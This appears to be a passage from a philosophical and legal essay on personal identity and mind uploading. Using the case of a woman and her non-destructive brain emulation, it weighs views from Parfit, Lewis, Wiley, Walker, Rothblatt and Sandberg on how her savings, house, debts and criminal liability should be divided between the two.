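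A stronger answer is that remembering something doesn't prove that one did it. In old age George IV "remembered" leading his troops at Waterloo, though he was never there. The emulation has a better case than the king, because its memories are accurate and come from the events themselves. But they may still be accurate memories of what another woman did. Philosophers use the term *quasi-memory* for a state just like memory, except that the person who has it need not be the one who had the experience. If Locke is right, the emulation did the work on those weekends as well as the original, but if the original alone is Ruth, only the original did it and the emulation merely quasi-remembers it. Examining the memory can't show which of these is true.

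Locke tied responsibility to consciousness in the same way as ownership of actions. On his view, if the emulation's memories entitle it to some of the savings, its memory of last year's fraud should also expose it to punishment. If the original keeps everything, the emulation gets no savings but isn't responsible for the fraud, and some people would accept those terms.

Even if the emulation earned nothing before Tuesday, its memories give it needs that a child doesn't have. It has the habits, plans and attachments of a woman with a house and a family, and on this view it has just learned that the house and family aren't its own. Whoever creates a person in that condition has arguably done more to make her badly off than a parent does. But the emulation needs less support in other ways, because it can do Ruth's job on its first day, while children can't look after themselves for many years.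 If a parent's duty of support ends when the child can earn a living, the original might owe the emulation almost nothing.

But an emulation that can do the job may still not be hired. Suppose Ruth is an accountant. If the emulation is legally a new person, it has no degree, licence or references, though it knows everything she knows. It would have to sit the examinations again and find a firm willing to hire a newly created person. If running it costs $1,500 a month and requalifying takes two years, the original would owe it $36,000 for the computer alone. That is 6 percent of Ruth's net worth, far less than the half it would get under equal shares.

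## The view that both are equal successors

If the emulation counted as Ruth's equal successor, it would have as good a claim to her $600,000 as the woman at home, and the natural settlement would be $300,000 each rather than an allowance for the emulation. Philosophers have offered three different arguments that could support this. Parfit argues that being the same person is not what matters in survival, and that what does matter connects the scanned person to both claimants. Michael Cerullo and Wiley hold that one person can continue along two branches, neither of which is the copy. David Lewis and Denis Robinson argue that when one thing seems to divide into two, there were two of them all along, which would mean that two women already shared Ruth's body when she bought the house.

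### Surviving without being the same person

In Parfit's case My Division, surgeons put half of his brain into each of two bodies, and he concludes that neither man is him. If identity were what mattered, he ought to dread this operation as much as death. Yet he would clearly have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half and thrown the other away. His relation to the man with that half is the same whether or not the other half is also transplanted, so the double operation lacks nothing that the single one preserves. He compares someone who dreads division to a person who thinks that a drug that would double his remaining years would kill him, except that with division the extra years run at the same time.

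Parfit thinks that *Relation R*, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity, is what matters. He defines *connectedness* as the holding of direct links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the later act that carries it out. Connectedness is *strong* if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of sixty can therefore be continuous with a girl of six even if she has forgotten almost everything the girl did.

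On this account, identity is Relation R plus uniqueness. A later person is Ruth if she has Relation R to Ruth and nobody else does. Parfit doubts that uniqueness could add much, because a second successor does not change the first one's relation to Ruth. To make this easier to accept, he imagines a community where all children are born as twins, and where a child who loses its twin and grows up alone suffers lasting harm. Parents there think it vital that every child have a twin. When some couples start having triplets, these children strictly speaking have no twins, but their parents would be foolish to grieve, because what mattered was having at least one sibling.

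Ruth's scan is closer to the Branch-Line Case, in which the traveller survives the scanner for a few days and talks to his replica on Mars. Parfit writes of the replica that "it seems clear that he is not me", since the two can talk to each other and only the traveller feels it when he pinches himself. But he thinks the relation between them contains almost everything that matters, and that dying while such a replica lives on is therefore about as good as ordinary survival.

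Parfit defends this with two analogies. Some sleeping pills wipe out the memory of the last half hour before sleep. If a man takes one and then solves a problem that has been worrying him, he must write himself a letter, because he won't remember the solution when he wakes. For that half hour he is, like the traveller, on a psychological branch that is about to end. Parfit also imagines being able to divide his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam into two streams of thought, each unaware of what the other contains. To communicate between them, he would have to write a note with one hand and pass it to the other. He says that the traveller could, if it helps, think of the replica as a second stream of his own rather than assume it is somebody else.

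These analogies involve minutes, but Ruth's two claimants may have forty years ahead of them. Parfit accepts that the length of time matters. In his view, if an old man is dying and his replica split off from him forty years ago, the replica's survival is better for him than ordinary death but not nearly as good as living on. So if Ruth's original learned on Tuesday that she had a week to live, she could take real comfort in knowing that the emulation would have her house. By the time she was eighty, however, she might feel about the emulation as she would about a sister.

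These claims are about what Ruth has reason to care about, and it takes a further argument to establish who owns what. If Parfit is right, Ruth had about as much reason on Monday to care about one of the women who would wake up as about the other. That is a good reason for her to provide for both, but it would not by itself entitle the emulation to anything she had failed to provide.

Parfit compares division to the split of the French Socialist Party in 1881. Given certain details, he says, we could know everything that happened without being able to say whether the old party had ceased to exist or had continued as one of the new ones. The question would then be empty, but if the old party had owned a building, somebody would still have had to decide who got it. Parfit allows that the law may need answers where there is nothing further to discover. We might rule, for example, that an audio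 system remains the same one if its new parts cost less than half its original price. He calls such rulings "mere decisions". A legislature could likewise decide that the emulation gets half of Ruth's estate, or nothing.

He does argue against the second decision. If one fact just consists in certain others, he says, only those others can matter. Suppose that being Ruth just consists in having a certain brain and certain memories. Then we should ask whether having the old brain is a good enough reason to receive $600,000, and "because she is Ruth" adds nothing. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that facts about brains and memories can matter because they make up the existence of a person. Property law works more as Johnston suggests. A land registry records that a person owns a house without recording what being that person consists in.

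Another of Parfit's examples counts against the emulation's claim to have earned Ruth's savings. The traveller thinks, "Snow is falling." Minutes later the replica wakes on Mars, seems to remember having just had that thought, and thinks, "So it must be cold." The replica believes that he had both thoughts, but Parfit says he is wrong, because the traveller had the first one. By the same reasoning, the emulation did not work the weekends that earned Ruth her savings. Parfit's argument gives Ruth equal reason to care about both women, but it doesn't make both of them the woman who earned the money.

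### One person on two branches

Defenders of *branching identity* hold that the emulation has Ruth's past as well. Wiley and Koene (2016) raise the idea briefly at the end of *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, which is mostly about destructive scans. For non-destructive scans, they recommend thinking of a mind as splitting into "multiple descendants of equal primacy", and they refer readers to longer treatments by Cerullo (2015) and Wiley (2014). Cerullo holds that consciousness continues wherever psychological structure does, even if that is in two places. Wiley compares the split to mitosis, in which one cell becomes two and neither is the original.

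This view seems to conflict with the argument from transitivity. If the original is the scanned person and the emulation is the scanned person, then the original should be the emulation, which she isn't. The argument depends on reversing the second statement, from "the emulation is the scanned person" to "the scanned person is the emulation". Wiley rejects this reversal because he treats personal identity as a relation that runs only from a later person to an earlier one. Similarly, two women can be daughters of the same mother without either being the other's daughter.

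He has two reasons for the restriction. He takes memory to be the basis of identity, and we only remember the past. There is also exactly one past, whereas the future is still open. So he thinks that asking on Monday which of the two women Ruth will become is a badly formed question. On Tuesday, we can ask each woman who she was on Monday, and both would be right to answer "Ruth".

The one-way relation also avoids a difficulty that Johanna Seibt finds in Parfit's account. In *Fission, sameness, and survival*, she argues that Relation R, as he specifies it, holds across the branches as well as along them. This could happen if a chain of continuity can run from the emulation back to Monday and then forward to the original, which would make the two women continuous with each other. Anyone who based entitlements on Relation R would then have to explain why the emulation has no stake in what the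 original earns next year. If the relation only runs backwards, the chain stops at Monday, and each woman keeps her own later wages.

But a relation that runs only one way is not identity in the logician's sense, as Wiley acknowledges. He blames the trouble on using one word for two things. Parfit would agree with him about nearly all the facts, including that there are two people on Tuesday and that each has full psychological continuity with the woman of Monday. Parfit accepts the standard logic of identity and says that identity isn't what matters, while Wiley uses the word for a relation with a different logic. This looks like a dispute about vocabulary, which shouldn't determine who gets a house.

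The difference between claims about the past and promises about the future could matter to a court. Wiley says that an upload's memories of earlier experiences are true memories of experiences that person really had, whichever set of atoms was involved. Title to property also depends on the past. A judge deciding who owns a house asks who bought it, and on Wiley's view both women can truthfully answer, "I did." Promises about the future are harder. If a pension fund has promised Ruth an income from the age of sixty-five, it will want to know now whom it will owe. Wiley would tell the fund to wait until then and ask who used to be the woman it made the promise to. By that time two women could say that they were, and the fund would have agreed to only one pension.

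Wiley also uses the distinction between a *type* and its *tokens*. Beethoven's Fifth is a single symphony, the type, and its thousands of scores and recordings are tokens. In the same way, he thinks, Ruth is a pattern that the brain at home and the computer both embody just after the scan. Once they have different experiences, they embody two patterns with a shared history. He accepts that the words "original" and "copy" apply to the bodies, since one is older, but he doesn't think they apply to the people. Mark Walker's *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*, which deals with legal and moral responsibility, also uses types and tokens to allow for branching.

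In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading could work only this way, because a mind could be sent to a computer only if it were an abstract object. A person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies. He adds that the leading theories of personal identity instead assume that a mind is a particular concrete thing.

It is hard to see how an abstract object could own a house. Beethoven's Fifth, for example, owns nothing. If the tokens are the owners instead, the token that signed the deed was the one made of neurons, and the original still has that token. The comparison with music explains rather well why the emulation is more than a forgery of Ruth, but it gives much weaker support to the emulation's claim to half the house.

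### Two women in one body

David Lewis wanted to keep both the ordinary logic of identity and the ordinary belief that identity matters. He thought of a person as spread out in time and made up of *person-stages*. Ruth from 9:00 to 9:01 on Monday is one stage, and Ruth during the next minute is another. His main observation, according to the course notes *Survival and Identity* (which share their title with Lewis's paper), is that relation R connects stages, while identity is a relation that a whole person has to herself. Parfit had contrasted the two as if they connected the same things.

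Lewis then called the relation between stages of one person the *I-relation* and argued that it is the same relation as Relation R. Theodore Sider explains in *All the World's a Stage* that Lewis meant this to end the conflict over which of them matters. If they are the same relation, psychological continuity and belonging to the same person matter equally.

Ruth's stages on Monday have Relation R to the stages at home on Tuesday and also to the stages on the server. The stages at home and those on the server do not belong together. So there are two chains of stages, and therefore two people:

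- one woman consists of all the stages up to the scan and then the stages at home
- the other consists of the same stages up to the scan and then the stages on the server

The original and the emulation are like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. Someone counting the people in the clinic's waiting room before the scan would count one, and Lewis thought this was a legitimate way to count people who share their present stage. On this view, the argument from transitivity fails because "the scanned person" never referred to just one individual. Denis Robinson later defended the same view for amoebas, arguing that there are two both before and after a split, so division doesn't increase their number.

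If two women shared Ruth's body, then both studied for her accountancy examinations, both gave up their weekends, and both signed the deed. The house would have had two owners since its purchase, although the registry recorded "Ruth" as one person. Giving the emulation half of the property would therefore take nothing that had ever belonged to the original alone. It would be like dividing the property of two partners who owned everything jointly and then separated. Both women would also have borrowed from the lender, and if there was a fraud, both would have committed it.

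This provides what Parfit's argument lacked, since the emulation did earn the money. It is also consistent with the principle that a third person can't affect who somebody is, because each woman would have been the same woman whatever happened to the other.

But the number of women who owned the house on Monday now depends on whether Ruth goes through with the scan on Tuesday. If she does, there were always two owners, and if she backs out, there was only ever one. Nobody could have found out which by examining her on Monday.

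Parfit calls Lewis's proposal elegant and ingenious but doesn't think it solves the problem. He rejects all such descriptions of division because they distort the concept of a person too much. He also pressed Lewis about a case like the original's early death. Suppose that on Monday both women want to survive, but the original dies on Friday and the emulation lives for decades. Only the emulation gets what she wanted, and it seems little consolation to the original that they once shared a body.

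Lewis answered that a shared stage can't have a wish about only one of the people who share it. It can't think "let *me* survive", only "let *us* survive", and that wish can be satisfied if at least one of them lives on. The same reasoning applies to the dispute over property. If Ruth said on Monday, "I want to keep my house," she can't have been favouring the original, because both women said it and "I" referred equally to each. To favour one of them, she would have needed a description, such as "whoever wakes up at home".

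### Only one of them has the old brain

Parfit and Lewis developed their arguments using cases in which the two later people are alike in every way that could matter. Ruth's scan lacks this symmetry because the original has the old brain as well as all the memories and intentions that the emulation has.

The objection threatens all three arguments because each assumes that psychological continuity counts even if it comes about through a scanner and a file. Parfit distinguishes the views that continuity needs its normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain; that it needs only a reliable cause; and that any cause will do. If continuity needs its normal cause, the emulation does not stand in Relation R to Ruth. On Wiley's account, it would then be a new person rather than a second branch of Ruth. On Lewis's account, the stages on the server would belong to somebody who began on Tuesday,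 and only one person would ever have occupied Ruth's body.

Parfit thinks that any cause will do for preserving what matters. If the brain is important only because it carries memory and character, and something else can carry them just as well, the survival of that particular brain should hardly matter. He compares the replica with artificial eyes that would give a blind person the same visual experiences as natural ones. What she has would be just as good as seeing, even if we might argue about whether she really *sees*. The scanner doesn't even have to be reliable. If a treatment usually fails but cures one patient completely, that patient's cure is as good as any other.

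Wiley and Koene give another argument against preferring the old brain. Many people who distrust scanning would accept gradual replacement, because they think the person stays where she is. But each device has to sit beside the neuron it replaces, some 10 to 100 microns away, so the neuron's work still jumps to a new place. Across a whole brain, these jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why, if we accept that, a few metres across a room should matter. The total is a little misleading, because no single neuron's work moves further than the thickness of a hair. Still, it is hard to say what distance would be too far, and they are right that a rule based on distance would look arbitrary.

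The original has a better argument than distance. Gradual replacement leaves only one candidate, so everyone has to accept her, but after Ruth's scan the old brain still works and the original Ruth wants her house back.

Parfit thinks a mild preference for one's own brain and body could be like a husband's wish to keep his actual wedding ring rather than an exact duplicate. He thinks only a strong preference would be irrational. Yet property law strongly protects claims to particular things. If a thief takes the ring and leaves a perfect duplicate, the husband can still demand the ring back. The original might say that she is asking for the same treatment.

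The comparison helps her only up to a point, because the law lets the husband recover his ring but doesn't decide who he is by checking whether his body contains the right matter. If Parfit is right that the old brain deserves only a little weight, it could work as a tie-breaker. The original might get first choice between the house and the savings, since she needs a bed and the emulation doesn't. Each would still get $300,000. An animalist will reject this as far too little, because she thinks the living body is Ruth, not a keepsake that Ruth owns.

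### If the original had died in the scanner

The emulation's best reply starts from a case in which the scan went wrong and Ruth's heart stopped on Monday afternoon. Many people who are willing to upload would say that the emulation should then have the house, the savings and the job, because it is all that is left of Ruth and it remembers being her. If her heart kept beating instead, nothing about the emulation itself would be different, as in Williams's objection to theories like Nozick's. The emulation can therefore argue that if its connection with Ruth was good enough for it to receive $600,000 in the first case, that connection should give it some claim in the second.

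Parfit makes the same comparison between one successor and two in My Division. The old brain doesn't affect the point. If the emulation could inherit everything from the woman after her death without having her brain, then its lack of her brain can't show that it has no connection with her while she is alive.

The reply works only against people who would let the emulation inherit after a fatal scan. An animalist, or someone who accepts Weber's view of persistence, would give the estate to Ruth's heirs in that case, and can consistently refuse the emulation when Ruth survives. But Nozick's followers have to explain why her survival makes a difference, as does anyone who buys a destructive upload and expects to keep his money.

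In English law, a person who finds a lost watch has a better claim to it than anybody except its true owner. If the owner turns up years later, the finder has to hand it back, even though nothing about the finder has changed. His claim was good while it lasted, but it was never the best possible claim. Perhaps the emulation's claim after a fatal scan is similar, and it takes the house because nobody with a better right is alive.

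Whether the emulation has an equal claim to the house while Ruth is alive depends largely on why we would give it the house if she had died. If the reason is that the emulation carries on Ruth's life, it does so just as much when she survives, and the finder is a poor comparison. If the reason is only that the emulation is the most suitable person available, then someone more suitable is available when Ruth survives. Most people who imagine waking up in a computer with their savings intact probably have the first reason in mind.

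Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't establish that each woman should have half, because the original can use it too. She would have kept everything if the file had been corrupt and the emulation had never run, so she can object to losing $300,000 just because a technician got the program to start. On this reasoning, each woman has a full claim to the $600,000 estate, so their claims total $1.2 million.

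The comparison with survival does not extend to property. Parfit's imaginary drug could double a man's years, and division could give Ruth two lives, but scanning her brain does not double her savings. Her two claimants are in much the same position as the creditors of a bankrupt who has only half the money he owes. Each creditor gets fifty cents on the dollar, even though each may have been owed the full amount. Equal shares for Ruth's claimants are best understood in the same way, as partial payment of two full claims. If Lewis is right, however, the claimants were co-owners from the beginning.

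### Sandberg's proposal and Ruth's money

One of the earliest statements of the equal-shares rule is Sandberg (1997), *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, a message to an email list. Another member had asked whether a duplicate should answer for a murder that the "original" committed just before the duplication. Sandberg began with a comic science-fiction story about an amoeba-like alien who was guilty of selling pornographic pictures to biologists on Earth, who had used them to illustrate mitosis in their textbooks. The alien escaped punishment by dividing. Both resulting individuals then claimed to be innocent and pointed out that they were under age.

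Sandberg suggested that when someone copies himself, his possessions should be "divided equitably between the copies". People might leave property to particular copies through a kind of will, or the copies might pool their possessions in a collective. They would renegotiate marriages and other social contracts. All copies would be equally responsible for their shared past, and all should be punished for crimes committed then.

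The rule divides the money between the two people but gives each the full punishment. Courts already treat partners this way, so the rule is less inconsistent than it seems. Two people who own a house together each have half its value, but two people who commit a robbery together don't each serve half a sentence. Sandberg gave no metaphysical argument for his rule, but it is what we should expect if Lewis is right that there were two people all along. If Ruth's fraud carries two years in prison, both women serve two years, and anyone who thinks only one person committed the fraud will find the total of four years excessive.

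Sandberg was thinking mostly of uploads that copy themselves. When one program becomes two, neither has an old brain, so the lopsidedness objection hardly arises. Extending his rule to Ruth and her emulation requires one of the arguments above and a reason to give her old brain little weight.

On that assumption, each woman gets $300,000. The original might keep the house and the $100,000 debt, while the emulation takes the savings. If its computer costs $1,500 a month, as before, the savings would cover 200 months, or nearly seventeen years, even if it earned nothing. Under the rule that the original keeps everything, she might have owed the emulation $36,000 and some help with its examinations.

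The division should cover what Ruth had at the time of the scan, not what either woman earns later. Suppose the case takes a year to settle. The house has risen to $440,000, and the original has saved $20,000 from her new wages, so the household is worth $660,000 after the debt. The original keeps the $20,000, but the rise in the house's value belongs to both if both had a right to the house from the start. That leaves $640,000 to divide equally, so the original ends up with $340,000 and the emulation with $320,000. If the emulation had been working too, it would keep its own savings.

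"Equitably" need not mean "equally". The original needs food and will age, while the emulation has to pay for electricity and might run for centuries. A judge could give more to the one with greater needs or the one less able to earn, but it is hard to say in advance which that would be. The original still has Ruth's accountancy licence, but the emulation may never need to retire. Equal status entitles each to have her needs considered, and half each is a sensible starting point if nobody can show that one needs more.

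If the two women formed a collective, as Sandberg suggests, they would not have to calculate each one's share. They could keep the house and savings in a common fund, pay their wages into it, and both draw on it. The lender could still seek its $100,000 from a single estate, but it would want to know whether either woman could spend the whole $300,000 without asking the other.

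## The view that the two remain one person in law

A common fund still has two owners, and either could one day ask for her half back. Some writers would avoid dividing anything by having the law treat both women as one *legal person* (anything that can hold rights and duties). On this view, Ruth owned a house and $300,000 in savings on Monday and still owns them on Tuesday, though she now has a body at home and a program on a server. She has one job, one vote and one debt of $100,000, so her employer, the electoral office and the lender don't need to change their records.

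### Rothblatt's shared identity

Martine Rothblatt, an American lawyer and entrepreneur, argues in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (2012) that several versions of a person can share one legal identity, the official record that ties rights and duties to a particular person. One objection is that the versions would soon have different experiences and become different people. Rothblatt answers that a single brain already contains conflicting feelings, and that someone who is "of two minds" about something is still considered one person. She calls a constant identity a fiction that helps people stay sane and survive, and she thinks it would be just as useful to a mind that runs in two places.

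The comparison to a person of two minds leaves out how such conflicts usually end. If Ruth is undecided about a job in Denver, she eventually accepts it or turns it down, because she has only one body to act with. After the scan, the original can turn the job down while the emulation accepts it. The firm then has both a signed contract and a refusal from Ruth, and someone needs a rule for deciding which one counts.

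Rothblatt writes mainly about people who come back after a legal death. A court would have to decide whether such a person never really died, so that the death certificate should be cancelled, or was newly born and needs a birth certificate. She thinks either answer works as well for several versions as for one. Ruth never died, so a court would not face this question, but her case has an added difficulty because the original is already using the identity that the emulation wants to share. Ruth's original would lose sole control of a house she lives in, a problem that might not arise if several versions were revived at once and the house was empty.

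Rothblatt had discussed living originals in an earlier blog post, *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010). She calls a software version of someone's mind a *mindclone*, and it would have to pass three tests before a government agency let it share the original's identity:

- The original swears that for at least a year the mindclone has shown the same personality, memories and values, and accepts that any reward or penalty that befalls the mindclone also befalls her.
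- The data and software behind the mindclone meet official standards.
- One or more psychologists, who might see the pair for an hour a week over at least a year, certify that the two share an identity.

Until then, whoever created the software person would owe it what a parent owes a child. So Ruth's emulation would share nothing on Tuesday. It would be a dependant for at least a year, and would then share the house only if the original took the oath. An original who wanted to keep everything could refuse, unless she had already agreed to a forking clause, a contract term about what happens if a party is copied.

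The 2012 article also describes how a version that wants its own identity could separate legally. It would go to court with expert psychological evidence that it has become different enough to count as a new person. It would then receive a birth certificate, or perhaps a new document called a "beingness certificate". Rothblatt also suggests "no fault" separation, modelled on no-fault divorce, which one version could seek from another that had become self-destructive. She expects most versions would never want to separate.

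No-fault separation would suit Ruth's emulation better than the psychological test. If the emulation wanted to leave on its first day, it would fail the test because it would still have Ruth's character, whereas a no-fault divorce doesn't require proof that either spouse has changed. The comparison with divorce also implies a different settlement from the comparison with birth, since divorcing spouses usually divide their property and newborns have none. Rothblatt doesn't choose between the two comparisons, so the emulation might leave with $300,000 or with only a certificate.

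### A person as a text with several copies

Mark Walker's account of persons could give Rothblatt's proposal the philosophical basis it needs. In *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), he uses the same distinction between types and tokens that Wiley illustrates with Beethoven's Fifth, but his main example is *Hamlet*. Shakespeare's handwritten manuscript disappeared long ago, yet people still read the play.

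Walker thinks that a person is a type, as *Hamlet* is, and that each body or computer running that person is a token. On this view, the bodily criterion is right about tokens and the psychological theory about types. "There can be only one of me" is true of the token but not of the type. The original and the emulation are therefore two tokens of one person, Ruth.

Walker argues that people care more about the type than the token. He asked people to imagine that a stroke will destroy much of their memory and intelligence within twelve hours, and that aliens can make a healthy replica of them but will let only one of the two bodies survive. Most preferred the replica. He compares this to choosing a complete copy of a lost Shakespeare play over a manuscript in Shakespeare's hand that lacks the last two pages.

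But Ruth's original is healthy, not about to have a stroke, and on Walker's theory a healthy original has the better claim. He says that in Parfit's Branch-Line Case the traveller on Earth has a better claim to be Parfit than the replica on Mars, because the traveller is the same type and token, while the replica is only the same type. The law would have to ignore tokens altogether to treat Ruth's two claimants as one owner.

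Walker argues that the law should base personal identity on psychology. He imagines two enemies, McCoy and Hatfield, who have invented a replicating machine. McCoy believes that he would survive as a replica, so he murders Hatfield and steps into the machine, which destroys his body and builds a new one. If the law identifies people by their bodies, McCoy is dead and the replica is innocent, since it didn't exist when Hatfield died. On McCoy's own view of survival, he has escaped punishment, and others would have reason to do the same. A harmless scan makes this trick less useful because the original murderer can still be imprisoned, though he might mind prison less if he believed that he was also free as an emulation.

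In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, Walker argues that any theory of identity that rules out fission will have trouble with punishment. Two replies appeared in the *Omsk Scientific Bulletin*. Mertsalov (2023), in *In defence of the standard psychological theory*, argues that the ordinary psychological theory can handle these cases and that Walker's approach is untenable. Nekhaev (2023), in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, draws on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, to propose that a person can be guilty of an act without being the person who committed it.

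If Nekhaev is right, the law could hold both women to Ruth's obligations without deciding what a person is. Company law already works much like this. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a fictional legal person isn't strictly identical to the system behind it, so a court can avoid some awkward questions about whether a copied or updated system is still the same one. Unlike a symphony, a company can own a house, even after all its staff have changed. A legislature could set up "Ruth" as something like a company with two members, whether or not it accepted Walker's theory.

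### The corporation, the dividual and the copyhood

Sandberg sketched two such arrangements in his 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Copy Rights*. In one, copying creates a kind of corporation that the person and the copy own and control equally. If they fall out, they can split it by standard legal means. In the other, the law recognises only a *dividual*, a collective that holds all the rights, while its members hold none. The dividual owns the property, and if one member robs a bank, the whole dividual goes to court. Illegally erasing a member counts only as vandalism, and a court may erase one as a sort of physical fine.

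A year later, on an email list, Sandberg proposed the *copyhood*, a relationship like a family but closer. He said everybody already belongs to a copyhood of one. Laws and contracts would specify whether they applied to an individual or to a copyhood. Each member would keep most of the traditional rights, because each is conscious, but copying would automatically create a company that the members owned jointly. If one died in debt, the debt could pass to the copyhood. A member could leave with the relevant part of the assets after settling debts and obligations. Marriages might need registering again.

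The emulation's safety depends heavily on whether each member of the shared legal person keeps its own rights. In her blog post, Rothblatt would allow an original to end a certified mindclone that has gone badly wrong, provided that it doesn't suffer. She says that this isn't murder, because the shared identity lives on, but that killing a software person that had never matched its original closely enough to be certified would be. She finds this ironic but defends it by comparing suicide with infanticide, since society lets people harm themselves in ways that it punishes when they harm others.

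The comparison with suicide fails because a suicide kills the person who decides on it, whereas Ruth's original would survive if she had the emulation terminated. Rothblatt also says that mindclones may do to originals whatever originals may do to mindclones, so the emulation could presumably have the original killed. A copyhood wouldn't permit either killing, because each member has her own right to life even though the members count as one owner of the savings account.

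### One of them borrows $50,000

Suppose that on Thursday the emulation borrows $50,000 as Ruth and puts it into a friend's restaurant, which fails. The original learns about the loan when the first statement arrives.

If the two are one legal person in every respect, Ruth borrowed the money and must repay it. Either woman can spend the whole $300,000, and the signature of one binds both. The lender can collect from the savings or the house. The original can't sue the emulation, because a legal person can't sue itself. She also can't report the emulation's spending as theft, because Ruth has only spent her own money.

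In Sandberg's corporation, the original has an equal say, but the fact that nobody asked her about the loan may not help her against the lender. Under the partnership law of most American states, a partner who makes an ordinary deal for the firm binds it even without permission, unless the other side knew the partner lacked permission. If the firm can't pay, its creditors can usually pursue the partners' own property. But partners can sue each other, so the original could at least demand that the emulation make up the loss.

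Now suppose the emulation wants to leave. Under the rules of the copyhood, the two must settle their debts first. They use $150,000 of the savings to pay off the old debt and the restaurant loan, which leaves $150,000 in cash and the $400,000 house, or $550,000 in all. If they divide this equally, each gets $275,000. To keep the house, the original must give the emulation all the cash and another $125,000, probably raised by mortgaging the house again.

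The original has lost $25,000 through a decision she didn't make. Charging the loan to the emulation's share would leave the original with $300,000 and the emulation with $250,000. Sandberg's phrase "the relevant part" is consistent with either result. Divorce courts sometimes make a similar adjustment when one spouse has gambled away the savings, and it seems fair here too.

The requirement to settle debts before leaving protects lenders, but it could trap the original. If the emulation had borrowed and lost $700,000, the copyhood would owe $800,000 and have only $700,000 in assets. The original couldn't leave, even though the loss would give her a strong reason to. Partnership law has a better rule, which lets a partner leave a firm that is in debt. She remains liable for its old debts but generally not for new ones, once the people who deal with the firm know she has gone.

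The two could also share duties but not money. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated this for software agents that sell their services. Each copy inherited its source's standing commitment but not its account balance. When a customer assigned a task to a family of copies, the family had a single duty to do it. Whichever agent did the task received the fee, and the others were released from the duty. With 16 agents, 16 copies and 64 tasks, every task got done.

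This would work well for Ruth's accountancy. If she has promised a client a tax return by Friday, either woman can prepare it, take the fee and free the other from the promise. But the emulation would also share responsibility for $100,000 of mortgage debt without owning any of the savings. The simulation doesn't show what should happen if neither woman pays, because no task in it ever failed. Gurney and Morstatter leave the rules for failure, liability and exit as open questions.

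### Growing apart

The longer the two women live separately, the odder it becomes to call them one person. Sudia (2004), in *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, a legal blueprint for artificial minds, observes that running copies of a program diverge from the first moment, at a rate that depends on how intense and transformative their experiences are. In Wiley's Carboncopies essay, patterns differ as soon as the experiences do. If Walker's types are equally strict, the original and the emulation are one person for perhaps a second.

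With a looser notion of a type, the original and the emulation would count as the same person for longer. The 1603 printing of *Hamlet* is only a little more than half as long as the next one, and most people would still call both of them *Hamlet*. But nobody has had to decide how many lines an editor can change before it becomes a different play, and a court would have to make a similar decision about Ruth. In *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Rothblatt says the interesting question is how far a mindclone and its original can differ without losing their common identity.

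Her earlier essay *What Are Mindclones?* sets no limit on how much the two can differ. Rothblatt expects most pairs to synchronise their memories continually over fast links. Some will decide to live apart, and she thinks that even they remain a single identity. She compares them to someone who spends ten years in Ethiopia and then ten in China. A friend who saw the traveller after each stay would notice great changes but still recognise the same person.

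The traveller, however, remembers Ethiopia while living in China. If the original had gone to one country and the emulation to the other, neither would remember both. One reader commented on the essay that a person and a double must be separate beings, since either can die while the other lives. That doesn't refute Walker, who would say that one token had died and the type had survived, but it explains why the type's survival might not console the token that was dying.

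Synchronising Ruth's two minds would also require a machine that could write memories into her living brain. Repeated scans might update the emulation with what the original experienced during the week, but the original would need such a machine to remember the emulation's week. Writing memories is a different and perhaps harder task than reading them.

A single set of rights may also be inadequate for two people who have grown apart. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a being that is one individual on Monday, a thousand duplicates on Tuesday and one individual again on Wednesday. Giving every duplicate a full share of votes and public money would encourage copying for votes, which worries Sandberg. But if all the duplicates split one share, those who want to go on living independently will be poor and underrepresented,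 or will have to merge with the others, which might be like a death sentence.

A right to leave answers much of this objection, because an emulation that left could have its own vote. But if leaving is quick, Ruth could have herself copied in September and cast two votes in November. Rothblatt's one-year period for joining suggests requiring a similar wait before a leaver can vote. The wait would burden an emulation that sincerely wanted its own life, but much less than having to share a vote forever.

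### Paying for what the other one does

Under Rothblatt's oath, the original accepts every penalty the emulation receives. In 2002 Sandberg considered a crime that one member of a copyhood commits without the others' knowledge or agreement. He thought the logical answer was to hold the entire copyhood responsible, as if its members were the owners of a company and part of the company had committed the crime. He added that the law sets limits, since a company doesn't commit murder whenever one of its employees kills somebody.

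Company law offers the original more protection than Sandberg suggests. Shareholders can generally lose their investment, but they don't go to prison for a fraud they knew nothing about. Partners may also have to pay for harm another partner does in the course of the firm's business, but even they don't serve each other's sentences. These rules suggest that the women might share damages if the emulation botches a client's accounts, while only the emulation should be punished if it steals from the client.

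Ruth's fraud before the scan is a harder case, because both women remember committing it. If they are one legal person, they presumably owe one sentence between them. In the 1997 email discussion in which Sandberg proposed equal shares, a contributor considered a murderer who made ten duplicates of himself and was sentenced to twenty years, with parole after eight. Divided among the ten duplicates, the eight years become 9.6 months each, or less than nine months if the original also serves a share. Anybody awaiting trial would therefore have a strong reason to be duplicated. And if one woman could discharge the duty for both, as in Gurney and Morstatter's scheme, the emulation could serve Ruth's two years while the original stayed at home.

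Partners accept liability for one another partly because they chose each other. Rothblatt argues that people will know their mindclones far better than they know their fiancées, and that fear of sharing a bank account doesn't stop most people from marrying. This is persuasive soon after the emulation is made, when the original can predict its spending from her own habits, but it will be less so ten years later. It might be sensible for joint liability to lapse after two years unless both the original and the emulation renew it.

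### Keeping the account from being emptied

With equal votes, either woman can block the sale of the house or a change of bank. Courts sometimes dissolve companies whose owners are deadlocked in this way. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, the emulation could also copy itself, call a meeting and win by two votes to one. A simple remedy from company law is to attach votes to shares rather than people. The emulation and its copy would then have a quarter of the votes each, and the original would keep her half.

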